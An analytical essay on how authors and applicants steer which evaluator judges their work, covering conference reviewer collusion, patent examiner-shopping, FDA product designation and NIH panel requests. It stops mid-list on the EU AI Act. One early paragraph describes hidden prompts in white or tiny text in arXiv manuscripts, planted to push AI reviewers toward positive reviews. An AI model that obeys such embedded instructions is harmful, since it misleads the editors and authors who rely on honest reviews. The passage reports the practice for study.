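# How a submission can steer the choice of its own evaluator

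## When a submission helps to choose its evaluator

Journals, conferences, patent offices and research funders usually want someone who knows the subject to judge each submission, and they look for that person using the submission's words, its references and the labels its author chose. An author can use this to influence who is selected. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, simulated an author and a reviewer working together at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine learning conference where software ranks possible reviewers for each paper. The author rewrote the paper's abstract, the reviewer trimmed the list of past papers in their profile, and the reviewer rose from 101st place to the top five about 92% of the time.

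The paper in that experiment is a submission, which is the thing to be evaluated along with everything its author enters with it, such as keywords, citations and suggested names. An evaluator is the person or model that judges a submission, such as a journal reviewer, a patent examiner or an AI judge (a language model that scores or compares submissions). A selection signal is any part of a submission that the selection process uses to pick an evaluator. At NeurIPS, the title and abstract were the signal, because the matching software ignored the rest of the paper. Steering means shaping a submission to make a wanted evaluator more likely to be chosen, or an unwanted one less likely.

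### Steering and persuasion

Steering affects who judges a submission. It is easy to confuse with persuasion, which affects what the judge concludes, because both lead to a better result for the author.

Hidden instructions to AI reviewers are a clear case of persuasion. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were planting such instructions in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 such manuscripts and sorts the prompts into four types, from simple commands to write a positive review to detailed evaluation frameworks. Researchers often hid the prompts in white or microscopic text, which a person would miss but a language model would read. The instructions can influence whichever model reads the paper, but they don't make an AI reviewer more likely to receive it.

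Most persuasion is legitimate, including clearer writing and corrected analysis. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in the writing and reviewing of research, reserves the word "manipulation" for attempts to shift a judgment without a matching improvement in the scientific evidence. Steering the choice of evaluator requires neither legitimate persuasion nor manipulation. It can change the outcome by changing who judges the work, even if the work and every evaluator's standards stay the same.

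A single edit can both steer the choice of evaluator and persuade whichever evaluator is chosen. For example, a new abstract may lead the software to pick a different reviewer and may also make the paper more appealing to all reviewers. We can separate these effects by imagining that the evaluator stays the same. Any advantage that remains comes from persuasion, and the rest comes from steering.

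### The signals and who reads them

| Selection signal | Who reads it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Text, mostly title and abstract | Matching software | Large computer science conferences, some observatories, journals with reviewer-finding tools |
| Citations | Editors, sometimes with the help of a software filter | Journals |
| Category labels: keywords, subject areas, classification symbols | Software, conference chairs or patent office staff | Conferences, observatories, journals, patent offices |
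| Suggested or excluded names | Editors, and ranking software at some journals | Journals |

Conference software compares the text of a submission with a reviewer's past papers and produces a similarity score, which estimates how well they match. Large computer science conferences typically combine this score with the subject areas that authors and reviewers select and with bids, in which reviewers declare their interest in particular papers (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*). Similarly, the Space Telescope Science Institute matches reviewers to telescope proposals by text, and the European Southern Observatory does so by keywords (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026, *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers*).

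Conferences automate reviewer assignment largely because they receive so many submissions. *Retrieve-then-Disambiguate* (Amado Olivo, Petrecca and Kerzendorf, 2026) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, though it adds that many fields still assign reviewers by hand.

When an editor chooses the reviewers, the manuscript's reference list is a natural place to start. Cambridge University Press's *Guide to finding Peer Reviewers* gives this as its first tip, but warns that authors may have cited colleagues or collaborators. Elsevier offers editors a tool that proposes up to 100 candidates for each manuscript. Its help page, *Find reviewers using Scopus in Editorial Manager*, says that editors can filter for candidates the manuscript cites. The page also lists the signals used to rank candidates, in order of importance. At journals that enable the option,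 the top signal is whether the corresponding author also suggested that person. The score for similar content comes third.

Authors can also ask editors not to invite particular reviewers. *How to Select Reviewers*, a guide from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), lists authors' recommendations as one source of reviewers and advises editors to check for requests to exclude someone. It also recommends using at least one reviewer whom the editor found independently of the author's suggestions.

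At the US patent office, the labels are classification symbols. USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications*, a chapter of the office's manual, describes an automated system that compares the symbols on an ordinary (utility) application with the fields each examiner covers, then considers other factors such as the examiner's workload. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2023) explained that only symbols for something the applicant claims count towards the routing. The patent office assigns the symbols, so applicants can influence them only indirectly, through the wording of their claims.

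People assign design and plant patent applications, and under the manual, they must take the claims more or less as written. The office believes that trying to work out the "real invention" at this stage would cause more errors than it fixed, and it leaves such questions to the examiner. The same reasoning applies to journals and conferences. Thoroughly checking whether a submission describes itself correctly would be a large part of the evaluation, and no evaluator has been chosen yet, so whoever makes the choice has to take the author's word for a good deal. Any corrections come later. A patent examiner who thinks the symbols on an application are wrong can challenge them, and the system may then send the application to someone else.

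### The price of ignoring content

An organiser could keep a submission from having any influence on who evaluates it by assigning evaluators at random. But a competent evaluator has to know the subject, and random assignment doesn't ensure that. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023) calls appropriate expertise "the key prerequisite for high-quality reviews".

The best evidence on how much a reviewer's expertise helps comes from medical research grants. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied committees at the US National Institutes of Health and looked for reviewers who had cited an applicant's work, a sign that they worked on closely related problems. These reviewers were "both better informed and more biased". They were better at telling strong proposals from weak ones in their own area, but they also favoured that area. The benefit of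 their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects, measured by the citations the work later earned, by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

The three per cent loss is modest, but it comes from excluding only the closest experts, and a lottery across all of medicine would presumably do far worse. Conference data support the same conclusion as Li's. Saveski and colleagues used assignments from AAAI 2022, an AI conference, with data on 8,450 papers, and estimated that giving text similarity more weight would produce better reviews. However, they measured quality by reviewers' self-reported expertise and confidence, which shows that reviewers felt familiar with a paper but not whether they judged it correctly.

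The words that help most in matching a submission to an expert are also convenient for steering the match, because authors choose them. Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues tested six matching methods on 435 telescope proposals and 379 reviewers. Each proposal had nominated a team member as a reviewer, and the study treated that person as a known expert on the proposal. A decades-old statistical technique that gives extra weight to distinctive words placed that person in the top 25 for 79.5% of proposals, compared with 51.5% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers attribute the gap to fine-grained differences in vocabulary between neighbouring subfields, which the language model smooths over.

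### What steering gains

Let *p* be the chance that a submission goes to a particular evaluator, *p′* the same chance after steering, and *a* the chance that this evaluator approves the submission. Then

gain = Σ (*p′* − *p*) × *a*

where the sum runs over every evaluator who might get the submission.

Suppose half the evaluators in a pool approve 80% of cases and the other half approve 40%. A random draw gives the author a 60% chance of approval. If the author can raise the chance of getting a lenient evaluator from 50% to 90%, the chance of approval rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. The 16-point gain is the 40-point increase in the chance of a lenient evaluator multiplied by the 40-point gap between the two groups' approval rates. Even perfect steering would raise the chance of approval only to 80%, the lenient evaluators' approval rate.

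The same calculation applies when an author can exclude an evaluator. If nine people in a pool of ten each approve 60% of cases and the tenth approves none, a randomly drawn evaluator approves a submission 54% of the time. Excluding the tenth person raises that to 60%.

An author can gain from this only if they at least partly control the signal. Otherwise *p′* equals *p* for everyone and the gain is zero. Authors rarely have complete control, since an editor can disregard a suggested name and a patent applicant has no say over how busy an examiner is, so they mostly just shift the odds.

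Steering also works only if evaluators differ. The chances of getting each evaluator add up to one, so raising the chance of getting one lowers the chance of getting others by the same total. If all evaluators would decide alike, *a* is the same for each of them, the increases and decreases cancel, and the author gains nothing from steering.

Evaluators do differ, often by a lot. NeurIPS twice sent a sample of papers to two independent committees. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 25.9% of 166 papers in 2014 and 23.0% of 882 papers in 2021. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fitted a model to the first-round ratings for ICLR 2027, another large machine learning conference. It estimated that two readings of the same paper correlate at just 0.19, where 1 would mean identical judgments.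 When the conference was simulated again with new reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with 32% if papers were accepted at random.

Figures like these overstate what an author can exploit, though, because they include random disagreement. If two reviewers each approved 60% of papers independently and at random, they would disagree 48% of the time, but an author would have no reason to prefer either of them. Steering depends on differences that someone can predict, such as a reviewer's known preference for a method or, as Li found, for their own field. The overall figures don't show how much of the disagreement at NeurIPS and ICLR is predictable.

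There is one more complication. The formula assumes that the edits which attract an evaluator leave every evaluator's opinion of the submission alone. If they change the chance of approval from *a* to *a′*, the total effect has a second part:

total change = Σ (*p′* − *p*) × *a* + Σ *p′* × (*a′* − *a*)

The first sum is steering and the second is persuasion, which can be negative. For example, an abstract full of a favourite reviewer's vocabulary may read badly. If that lowers approval by five percentage points with every evaluator in the earlier example, the author's overall approval is 71% instead of 76%, and steering is still worthwhile.

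### From honest fit to fraud

Plenty of steering is harmless, and some is required. IEEE VIS, a conference on data visualisation, requires authors to choose one of six areas for their paper, each with its own chairs, who assign committee members to the papers. If a paper could fit more than one area, IEEE VIS's *area model* tells authors to check which chairs' expertise is related to the work. This is honest fitting, in which the author uses accurate signals to reach someone who can understand the submission. It may well raise the chance of acceptance, since an expert can recognise merit that an outsider would miss. A positive gain in the formula therefore doesn't prove misconduct.

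Strategic choice begins when several evaluators are qualified and the author aims for the one most likely to approve the submission. Patent lawyers discuss this openly. Law360's *6 ways to guide applications under new patent classification* advises them that careful drafting, informed by the classification system, may direct an application to particular art units, the groups of examiners who each handle one field of technology. Even when everything in the application is true and the examiner is independent, this makes the process less fair, because two equally good inventions may meet different standards depending on how well informed the applicants' lawyers are.

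Fraud involves a false signal or an evaluator who is not independent. An author might invent a reviewer or misdescribe the work. In a collusion ring, members arrange to review each other's papers favourably, so the approval chance *a* is close to 100% before anyone reads the paper. This makes collusion the most rewarding kind of steering. Hsieh and colleagues simulated this arrangement at NeurIPS.

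An editor cannot tell from a well-chosen keyword alone whether the author wanted an expert, a lenient expert or a friend. Checking that a suggested reviewer exists and has no recent papers with the author catches some fraud, but it does not detect an author who chooses strategically among qualified strangers.

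## Patent applications written to reach lenient examiners, 1876 to 2026

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed a US patent application for the telephone, titled "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government later sued Bell's company. Its complaint, quoted in Crouch's *An Old Trick in the Patent Book*, charged that Bell had "purposely framed his said application and claim in ambiguous and general terms" and had not said that the invention had anything to do with transmitting speech. The government alleged that the examiner therefore misunderstood what Bell was claiming and never looked into earlier work on sending speech by wire. Crouch mentions the work of Reis and Meucci, and a notice that Elisha Gray filed at the patent office on the same day as Bell. The office granted Bell's patent on 7 March.

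The patent survived the litigation, and the story of the confused examiner comes from the government's side of it. The story is not quite a case of steering, because in the passages Crouch quotes, the government objects to where the examiner searched but doesn't claim that a franker title would have brought Bell a different examiner. Today an application's wording affects both the search and the choice of examiner, because the office uses it to decide which field the invention belongs to. Crouch presents Bell as a forerunner of what patent lawyers now call targeted drafting, which means framing an application so that the office sends it to a favourable art unit.

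### How an application reaches an examiner

A patent application describes the invention and lists claims, which define what the patent would cover. Most applicants also list some prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications relevant to whether the invention is new.

*Patent Examiner Specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2017) describes how the patent office routed applications in the 2000s, the period most of the research covers. The office gave each application a serial number, and a contractor assigned it to at least one of more than 150,000 subclasses. The classification determined the art unit, and a supervisor there chose the examiner. The supervisor could also correct the classification or ask another art unit to take the application.

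Applicants could influence the choice of art unit through their wording, but the choice of examiner was harder to influence. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors. They learned that most supervisors assigned applications within a subclass by the last digit of the serial number, which applicants don't control. A minority gave the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner had just finished one, and applicants don't control that queue either.

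In October 2020 the office began to replace this with the automated system from the previous section, which usually picks an individual examiner without a supervisor's involvement. The system uses symbols that contractors assign from a newer classification, which the office shares with its European counterpart. According to *CPC Classification*, a page by LexisNexis, which sells patent analytics, the software looks for the examiners with the most experience of those symbols and chooses between equally qualified ones by workload.

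The change went badly, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023). Some examiners complained that the software was sending them applications they weren't qualified to examine, and in August 2022 the office paused the transition and went back to routing by the old class symbols. The USPTO's manual, last modified in March 2026, still describes the new system and does not mention the pause. Its passage on routing was revised in July 2022, a month before the pause, but a passage on correcting classifications, revised in January 2024, is also written as if the new system were running. It is therefore unclear which set of symbols the office uses to assign applications today. This may not matter much for steering, since under both systems a contractor classifies what the applicant wrote,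 and the classification largely determines who examines the application.

The contractors who classify new applications make many mistakes, so an application worded to reach a particular art unit may still go to another. Their contracts allow an error rate of 10%, but the two firms averaged 19% and 27% between March 2021 and December 2022. The patent office accepted their work anyway to avoid delaying examination. Because errors are so common, an odd classification also attracts little suspicion.

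An examiner's challenge to the symbols can move an application only if managers agree and the examiner has not yet issued a first decision on it. Challenges help with applications that an examiner doesn't want, but they do much less about a steered application that plausibly falls within the examiner's field. The auditors found that the office had no measure of whether applications were reaching the right examiner. One official told them that success was evident when an examiner did not try to have an application rerouted, a standard that a successfully steered application also meets.

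### How much the examiner matters

Lemley and Sampat tracked 9,960 original applications filed in January 2001. By June 2008, the office had granted 72%, and applicants had abandoned almost all the rest. Lemley and Sampat also compared examiners within the same art unit by how long they had worked at the office. Examiners in their first two years granted about 66% of applications, and the rate was 11 percentage points higher for those with eight or more years.

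The veterans also searched less. In the patents they granted, they cited 1.7 fewer earlier patents than the newcomers did, against a baseline of about 6.6. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to have granted a patent without ever rejecting the application, which happened with only 18% of granted applications overall.

The serial-number method makes it unlikely that veterans granted more patents simply because supervisors gave them better applications. Lemley and Sampat also tested this explanation with 2,761 applications that the inventors had filed at the European Patent Office too. Where the European office had granted a patent, the American examiner's experience made no detectable difference to whether the application succeeded. Where it had rejected the application, experienced American examiners were more likely than new ones to grant it. This suggests that leniency mainly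 helps doubtful applications. An applicant with a strong invention would probably get the patent from either kind of examiner, and so has little to gain from steering.

One likely reason for the difference is that examiners get fewer hours per application as they rise through the grades. In an example from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, a junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for a fishing lure application, more than double the allowance of an examiner at the top grade (*Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts*, 2025). Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million applications that the office closed between 2002 and 2012, using promotions to separate the effect of time from that of experience. They found that examiners with less time searched less for prior art. Time pressure has since grown. GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*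 (November 2026) reports that the office now requires examiners to review more applications to shrink a backlog of about 756,000.

Seniority is only a crude guide to how an individual examiner behaves, though. Lemley and Sampat tried to predict how many earlier patents an examiner would cite. The art unit alone accounted for 18% of the variation, and adding the examiner's identity raised this to 53%, with both figures adjusted for the number of variables. Someone who knows an examiner's record therefore knows far more than someone who knows only the art unit, and analytics companies sell grant records.

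Steering an application toward experienced examiners rather than new ones would, on average, help an applicant only a little. Under the gain formula from the previous section, raising the chance of getting an experienced examiner instead of a new one from 30% to 60% would add only about three percentage points to the chance of a patent. To gain much more, an applicant would need to target particular examiners, or an art unit with a very different grant rate.

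### Specialists inside an art unit

If supervisors really assigned applications by serial number, an application's content would not affect which examiner in the art unit received it. Righi and Simcoe tested this on 2,717,032 applications from late 2000 to the end of 2012, handled by 12,338 examiners in 590 art units.

They borrowed a method that economists use to study whether an industry clusters in particular cities. For each technology subclass, they compared the share of applications that each examiner received with that examiner's share of all applications in the art unit. One of their two measures is

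D = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the examiner's share of the subclass, *q* is the examiner's share of the art unit's whole workload, and the sum runs over the examiners. Take an art unit of ten examiners with equal workloads. If each of them gets a tenth of the applications on, say, battery casings, *D* is zero. If one person gets all of them, *D* is ln 10, or about 2.3. Righi and Simcoe then checked whether the values were higher than random assignment would produce.

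Examiners specialised strongly even within an art unit, more in biotechnology and chemistry than in computing. The pattern was weaker among applications in the same subclass, but it didn't vanish. So either the interviews about serial numbers describe only part of what supervisors did, or examiners swapped applications afterwards. In both cases, an application's subject had some influence on who in the art unit examined it, which gives an applicant a possible way to influence the choice.

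The finding also complicates the evidence on lenient examiners, because some of the gap between two examiners' grant rates may come from the different technologies they handle. The problem looks small, since Righi and Simcoe found that accounting for the technology subclass only modestly changed the estimated effect of an examiner's leniency.

More specialised examiners granted fewer patents and narrowed the claims more. Righi and Simcoe suggest that specialists find relevant prior art more easily. In medical research grants, by contrast, Li found that the closest experts favoured applications in their own area. A grant applicant who steers towards an expert may therefore get a judgment that is both competent and sympathetic. A patent applicant who wants leniency may do better with an examiner who knows the field less well, so it is harder to defend patent steering as a search for someone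 who understands the work.

### Citing some patents early and others late

US patent applicants must disclose prior art that is relevant to whether their invention can be patented. They do this in information disclosure statements, and they can file several. The patent office receives the first before it chooses an examiner and the later ones afterwards.

Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, examined how firms used this timing in 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006. Firms were more likely to cite a patent in the first statement if a lenient examiner had handled it. They tended to hold back citations to patents handled by tough examiners until a later statement, when the citations could no longer affect the assignment. A firm can do this and still disclose everything, because it eventually cites both kinds of patent.

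The strategy works only if citations influence the choice of examiner, as Barber and Diestre assume. A citation suggests that the new invention resembles the earlier one, so whoever examined the earlier one is an obvious candidate to examine the new one. Journal editors similarly use reference lists to find reviewers. The examiner specialisation that Righi and Simcoe found makes this influence plausible for the 2000s, even if many supervisors assigned applications by serial number. Citations may have less influence now, since the manual's description of automated routing lists class symbols, workload, backlogs and links to earlier applications, but not citations.

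Barber and Diestre found this behavior among the firms with the most to gain, those working on technologies of high strategic importance in fields with patent thickets, where many overlapping patents cover the same ground. Even these firms did it only where they faced a low risk of litigation. The study's summary does not give the size of these tendencies.

Filing records show when a firm cited a patent, but not why. A firm may cite a patent late because it learned of it late, for example from a search by a foreign patent office. For this to explain the results, tough examiners would have to have handled a disproportionate share of the patents that firms discovered late. That could happen if toughness varies between technologies and firms know some technologies better than others. It is harder to see why it would happen mainly where a patent was valuable and litigation rare, so the conditions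 that Barber and Diestre identify strengthen their case but don't prove it. Firms in a patent thicket have more prior art to find and might well find more of it late.

Finding out whether the tactic worked would require knowing who would have examined the same application if its citations had been in a different order. An experiment could randomize the order, but a firm with an important invention would have little reason to take part.

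Righi and Simcoe's data give some reason to doubt that firms succeeded in reaching lenient examiners on a large scale. They found no evidence that particular examiners specialised in applications with broad claims or in important applications, which they identified by the size of the patent family (roughly, how many countries the applicant sought protection in). If many firms had steered their most important inventions to lenient examiners, those applications should have clustered with those examiners. Still, a minority of firms could have done it without a detectable effect in 2.7 million applications, and an invention can matter a great deal to a firm's strategy without having a large patent family.

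### Targeted drafting and the tools for it

Changing the claims is more direct than timing the citations, and commercial software can help. LexisNexis sells Tech Center Navigator (formerly PathWays), which analyzes part of a draft application and predicts which art units are likely to receive it. The company's PatentAdvisor service compares those art units, including their mix of "difficult," "moderate" and "easy" examiners, and can suggest language to add or leave out. LexisNexis promises that users can improve their odds of getting an applicant-friendly examiner. This is a marketing claim, and the company's page gives no comparison between applications written with the advice and similar ones written without it.

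IPWatchdog's June 2020 article *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* demonstrates the tool on an electric vehicle charging station. Starting from a real patent, the writer drafted a detailed claim for a charging method in which sensors check that two parts line up before power flows. The tool predicted two likely art units, both of which allowed about 82% of applications. The writer then cut the claim down to requesting, converting and transmitting power. The top predictions hardly changed, but a business-method art unit appeared in third place, with an allowance rate nearly 40 percentage points lower. When the writer added a step for billing the user's account, the tool predicted a business-method art unit.

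According to the tool, adding a step to the claim would send an application for the same charging station to much tougher examiners. The added step also makes the claim narrower, because the patent would then cover only methods that include it, and one would normally expect a narrower claim to be easier to get.

These are predictions, though, and the writer did not file the claims to see which art units they reached. For the detailed claim, the tool gave its first choice only a 52% chance and its second choice 14%. The 40-point gap also overstates what an applicant could gain by avoiding the business-method art units. Examiners there reject more applications partly because many business methods conflict with the US rule against patenting abstract ideas. An application that merely avoids the word "billing" may meet the same objection elsewhere. If the new wording makes the invention look more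 technical to any examiner, some of the benefit comes from persuasion rather than steering.

Practitioners disagree about how widely this matters. In the comments under the article, one reader reported that colleagues in chemistry and biotechnology had seen no great differences between art units, while another said that very low allowance rates were common in the life sciences too. A third described copying an art unit's description word for word into an application to attract that unit, and filing follow-up applications to get away from a bad examiner. These are anecdotes, but they show that some lawyers deliberately steer their applications and say so.

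The article appeared a few months before the office introduced automated routing. A commenter who signed as an examiner predicted that the change would probably make the LexisNexis tool useless unless the company reprogrammed it to target individual examiners. When software matches an application directly to an examiner's past work, an applicant who can reproduce the match can aim at that examiner instead of a whole art unit. But the assignment also depends on workloads and backlogs, which change constantly and which an applicant cannot easily see.

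### What a lenient grant is worth

Applicants want a patent that will also survive in court, where a competitor can later try to have it declared invalid. Barber and Diestre describe this as a drawback of examiner-shopping, because lenient examiners usually grant weaker patents, which are more likely to end up in court and to lose there.

The risk of litigation affects which examiner an applicant should prefer, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a lenient examiner grants 80% of applications and half of those patents would survive a court challenge, while a tough examiner grants 60% and four in five would survive. If nobody ever sues, the applicant has an 80% chance of a usable patent with the lenient examiner and 60% with the tough one. If a challenge is certain, the chances are 40% and 48%. The tough examiner is the better choice only when the chance of a challenge is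 above about 71%.

Challenges to patents are rare but often succeed. GAO cites a study in which courts found about 40% of litigated patents invalid, but cautions that litigated patents may not represent patents in general. The patent office says this is because companies tend to pay for licences to strong patents and fight weak ones.

A weak patent can earn money without being tested in court, because a company may buy a licence to avoid an expensive lawsuit. Feng and Jaravel (2020), in *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, found that patent assertion entities, firms that make their money by enforcing patents rather than selling products, overwhelmingly buy patents granted by lenient examiners. An applicant who means to sell the patent may therefore lose little by having a lenient examiner. Other companies bear much of the cost through licence fees and legal bills. Barber and Diestre expect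 weak patents to accumulate in fields where litigation is rare, because examiner-shopping is most attractive there and courts seldom get the chance to invalidate the patents.

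## Applicants' own labels at regulators and research funders since the 1990s

Some public bodies ask applicants who should evaluate their submissions, unlike the US patent office, where applicants can only steer the choice of examiner indirectly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has companies recommend which of its review centres should handle an ambiguous medical product, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives grant applicants a form for requesting a review panel. Under the EU's AI Act, a company's own assessment can take an AI system out of the class with the strictest rules.

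### Drug or device

The FDA reviews drugs, medical devices and biological products such as vaccines in separate centres. A combination product, such as a lotion sold with a sponge applicator, could plausibly go to more than one of them. The FDA assigns it to the centre responsible for its "primary mode of action". This rule dates from 1991 and still appeared in June 2026 as *§ 3.4 Designated agency component* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations.

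The choice of centre can save a company millions of dollars in fees. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,682,003 in fiscal 2026 for a drug application with clinical data. That year a 510(k), the filing for a device that resembles one already on the market, cost $26,067, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2026 user fee rates*. Not every device qualifies for a 510(k), but even a full device application cost $579,272. The gain formula from the first section omits this saving because it counts only the chance of approval, but the saving gives a company a reason to steer even when it expects approval from either centre.

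The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 3* defines the primary mode of action as the one expected to contribute most to the product's "overall intended therapeutic effects". FDA first decides whether each part of the product acts as a drug, a device or a biological product. A part cannot count as a device if it achieves its "primary intended purposes" through chemical action in or on the body. FDA then decides which part contributes most. If it can't tell with reasonable certainty, the product goes to the centre that already handles combinations raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If no centre does, the product goes to the one with the most relevant expertise. The word "intended" lets companies influence which centre reviews a product, because they state what the product is for.

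A company that wants a binding answer files a Request for Designation. In at most 15 pages, it describes every way the product works, says which is the most important and recommends a centre to review it. FDA then has 60 days to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the company's recommendation becomes the decision. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* has contained this default since 1997. It lets FDA change the assignment later only with the company's written consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence.

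FDA meets its 60-day deadline for choosing an evaluator, though a late decision could in theory leave the choice to the applicant. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2024 counts 48 requests, 34 of which the agency found too incomplete to file. That screening protects FDA because the 60 days start only when it accepts a request. FDA issued 11 decisions that year, none of them late, with a median time of 60 days, so at least six took the full 60 days. None of the 11 classified a product as a device alone.

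Companies can also, in effect, try out a label before committing to it by asking for informal feedback through a "Pre-RFD". FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025) points out that companies can use this feedback to decide whether to file a formal request and how to frame it. FDA met its 60-day goal for Pre-RFDs in only 74% of cases, and no default applies when it misses that goal.

The blog belongs to a law firm that represents companies in these disputes. The firm says most companies that ask for this feedback want the device label, and it complains that FDA favours the drug label. In fiscal 2024, FDA's informal feedback did point to the drug centre for 21 of 28 combination products. This suggests companies often don't get the label they want, but it isn't good evidence of bias, because a company whose product is clearly a device has little reason to ask.

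Most companies seem to skip the formal request. FDA received 645 original applications for combination products in fiscal 2024 but made only five formal designations of such products. A company can file with the centre it thinks is right. If that centre has doubts, it can consult FDA's Office of Combination Products, which also decides the formal requests.

### Prevor's skin wash

The French company Prevor makes Diphoterine Skin Wash, a pressurised canister of liquid that workers spray on their skin after a splash of acid or alkali. The liquid is about 96% water. Prevor had sold the product abroad as a device since 1996, and in August 2009 asked the FDA to classify it as a device too. According to Prevor's request, physically washing chemicals off the skin accounted for about 90% of the product's effect, and neutralising them for about 10%.

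FDA disagreed. It called the canister a device but the liquid a drug, because the liquid worked "at least in part" through chemical action. Since the liquid contributed more than the canister, FDA assigned the product to its drug centre. Prevor appealed within the agency, lost, and sued.

In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2012), the US District Court for the District of Columbia threw out FDA's decision. The law excludes a product from the device class only if it achieves its primary purposes through chemical action. The court found that FDA had treated every purpose as primary and any chemical contribution as enough to exclude the product. FDA had also dismissed Prevor's studies without citing scientific evidence of its own. It already regulated a similar product, a decontamination lotion with a sponge, as a device-led combination.

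FDA reconsidered and reached the same result in 2013. This time it relied on another sentence in Prevor's request, in which Prevor described the product's purpose as helping to "prevent and minimize accidental chemical burn injuries", and argued that chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to that purpose. In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014), the same court accepted the broader purpose because Prevor itself had written it. But the court threw out the decision again, ruling that contributing to a purpose is not the same as achieving it. It also refused Prevor's request to declare the product a device.

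FDA (2015) then classified the product as a drug-led combination for a third time, largely because of what Prevor and its affiliates had written. Prevor's website attributed the product's success to its "amphoteric and chelating properties", which are chemical. Papers by people affiliated with the company did the same. FDA also noted that an emergency shower must deliver 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes, while Prevor's largest canister held just over one gallon. It reasoned that if so little liquid could prevent burns, the chemistry must be responsible.

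Even the experiments that Prevor submitted to support the device label were evidence against it. In one, researchers dripped liquid into a small beaker of strong alkali and let it overflow until the pH fell from 14 to 9. This took 149 ml of water but only 68 ml of Diphoterine. Prevor took the result to show that the product mainly pushes chemicals away, but in that case the two liquids should have performed about equally well.

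Prevor had an incentive to describe the product in two ways. Customers would buy it because its chemistry made it better than water, but it could be labeled a device only if the chemistry was secondary. FDA could compare the two descriptions because it read the company's website and published papers as well as its request. Conference software that reads only a title and abstract cannot make that kind of comparison.

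Prevor openly tried to steer the choice of its evaluator, and FDA could overrule it. The case doesn't show that Prevor was dishonest, although FDA called the 90/10 split "wholly unsupported" by the company's evidence. The question of who should evaluate the product took up more than five years between Prevor's request and FDA's third decision. FDA would not review whether the wash was safe or effective until Prevor applied to sell it.

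### Asking for a grant panel

NIH assigns each grant application to a study section, a panel of scientists that judges its merit, and to an institute or centre that may then fund it. If an applicant makes no request, referral staff choose both with the help of "knowledge-based technologies", according to NIH's *Use the PHS Assignment Request Form*, archived in 2017. NIH's 2015 draft *PHS SF 424 (R&R) Forms Version C Application Guide* describes combining applicants' requests with an analysis of the application's content. Applicants who leave the form blank can therefore still influence the assignment through how they describe the project in the title, abstract and aims.

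The NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Request a Scientific Review Group* says that applicants can use a form to name a preferred study section and institute, list potential reviewers who may have a conflict of interest, and describe the expertise that the review needs. The center ignores assignment requests in a cover letter. Under the form's instructions, NIH's *G.600*, the preferences go to the staff who handle assignment and review, but not to the reviewers or the institutes' programme staff. A reviewer therefore won't learn from the form that the applicant asked for their panel.

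NIH applicants may not name the reviewers they want. *Encouraging Use of the PHS Assignment Request Form in Applications* (August 2026) says that staff ignore such names because of possible conflicts of interest and will probably be "even more hesitant" to recruit those people. Recommending a friend could therefore backfire. An applicant could still steer the choice by describing the necessary expertise so narrowly that only a few laboratories have it. An applicant could also try to keep out a critic by listing them as having a conflict, although the staff who manage conflicts can judge whether the claim is genuine.

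NIH staff can overrule any of these preferences. The 2017 advice said that staff usually honoured requests but could depart from them because of referral guidelines or workload. NIH's *PHS Assignment Request Instructions*, from 2019, say that the choice of institute depends on the best match between the application, the funding call and the institute's mission, with preferences considered when possible. NIH thus officially allows applicants to try to steer their assignment, but how much this helps them is an open question.

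Success rates alone can't show whether requesting a panel helps an applicant. Panels receive different applications and institutes have different budgets, so a high success rate may reflect strong proposals or plenty of money. A clean test would send the same applications to two panels. Li's study of NIH committees found that reviewers who worked on closely related problems favoured proposals in their own area, so an applicant might do better with a panel that includes them. But Li studied connections between reviewers and applicants, and did not measure what applicants gain by requesting a panel.

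An applicant may gain little from a panel that scores everyone generously. NIH has traditionally ranked many applications against others scored by the same panel, which cancels most of the benefit of lenient scoring. Under that system, an applicant gains more from a panel that particularly values the topic or has weaker competing applications.

### Opting out of the EU's high-risk class

Applicants to the FDA and NIH state a preference, but someone else normally makes the choice. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the company that provides an AI system make an important part of the choice itself. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

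A system can qualify for the exemption if it

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
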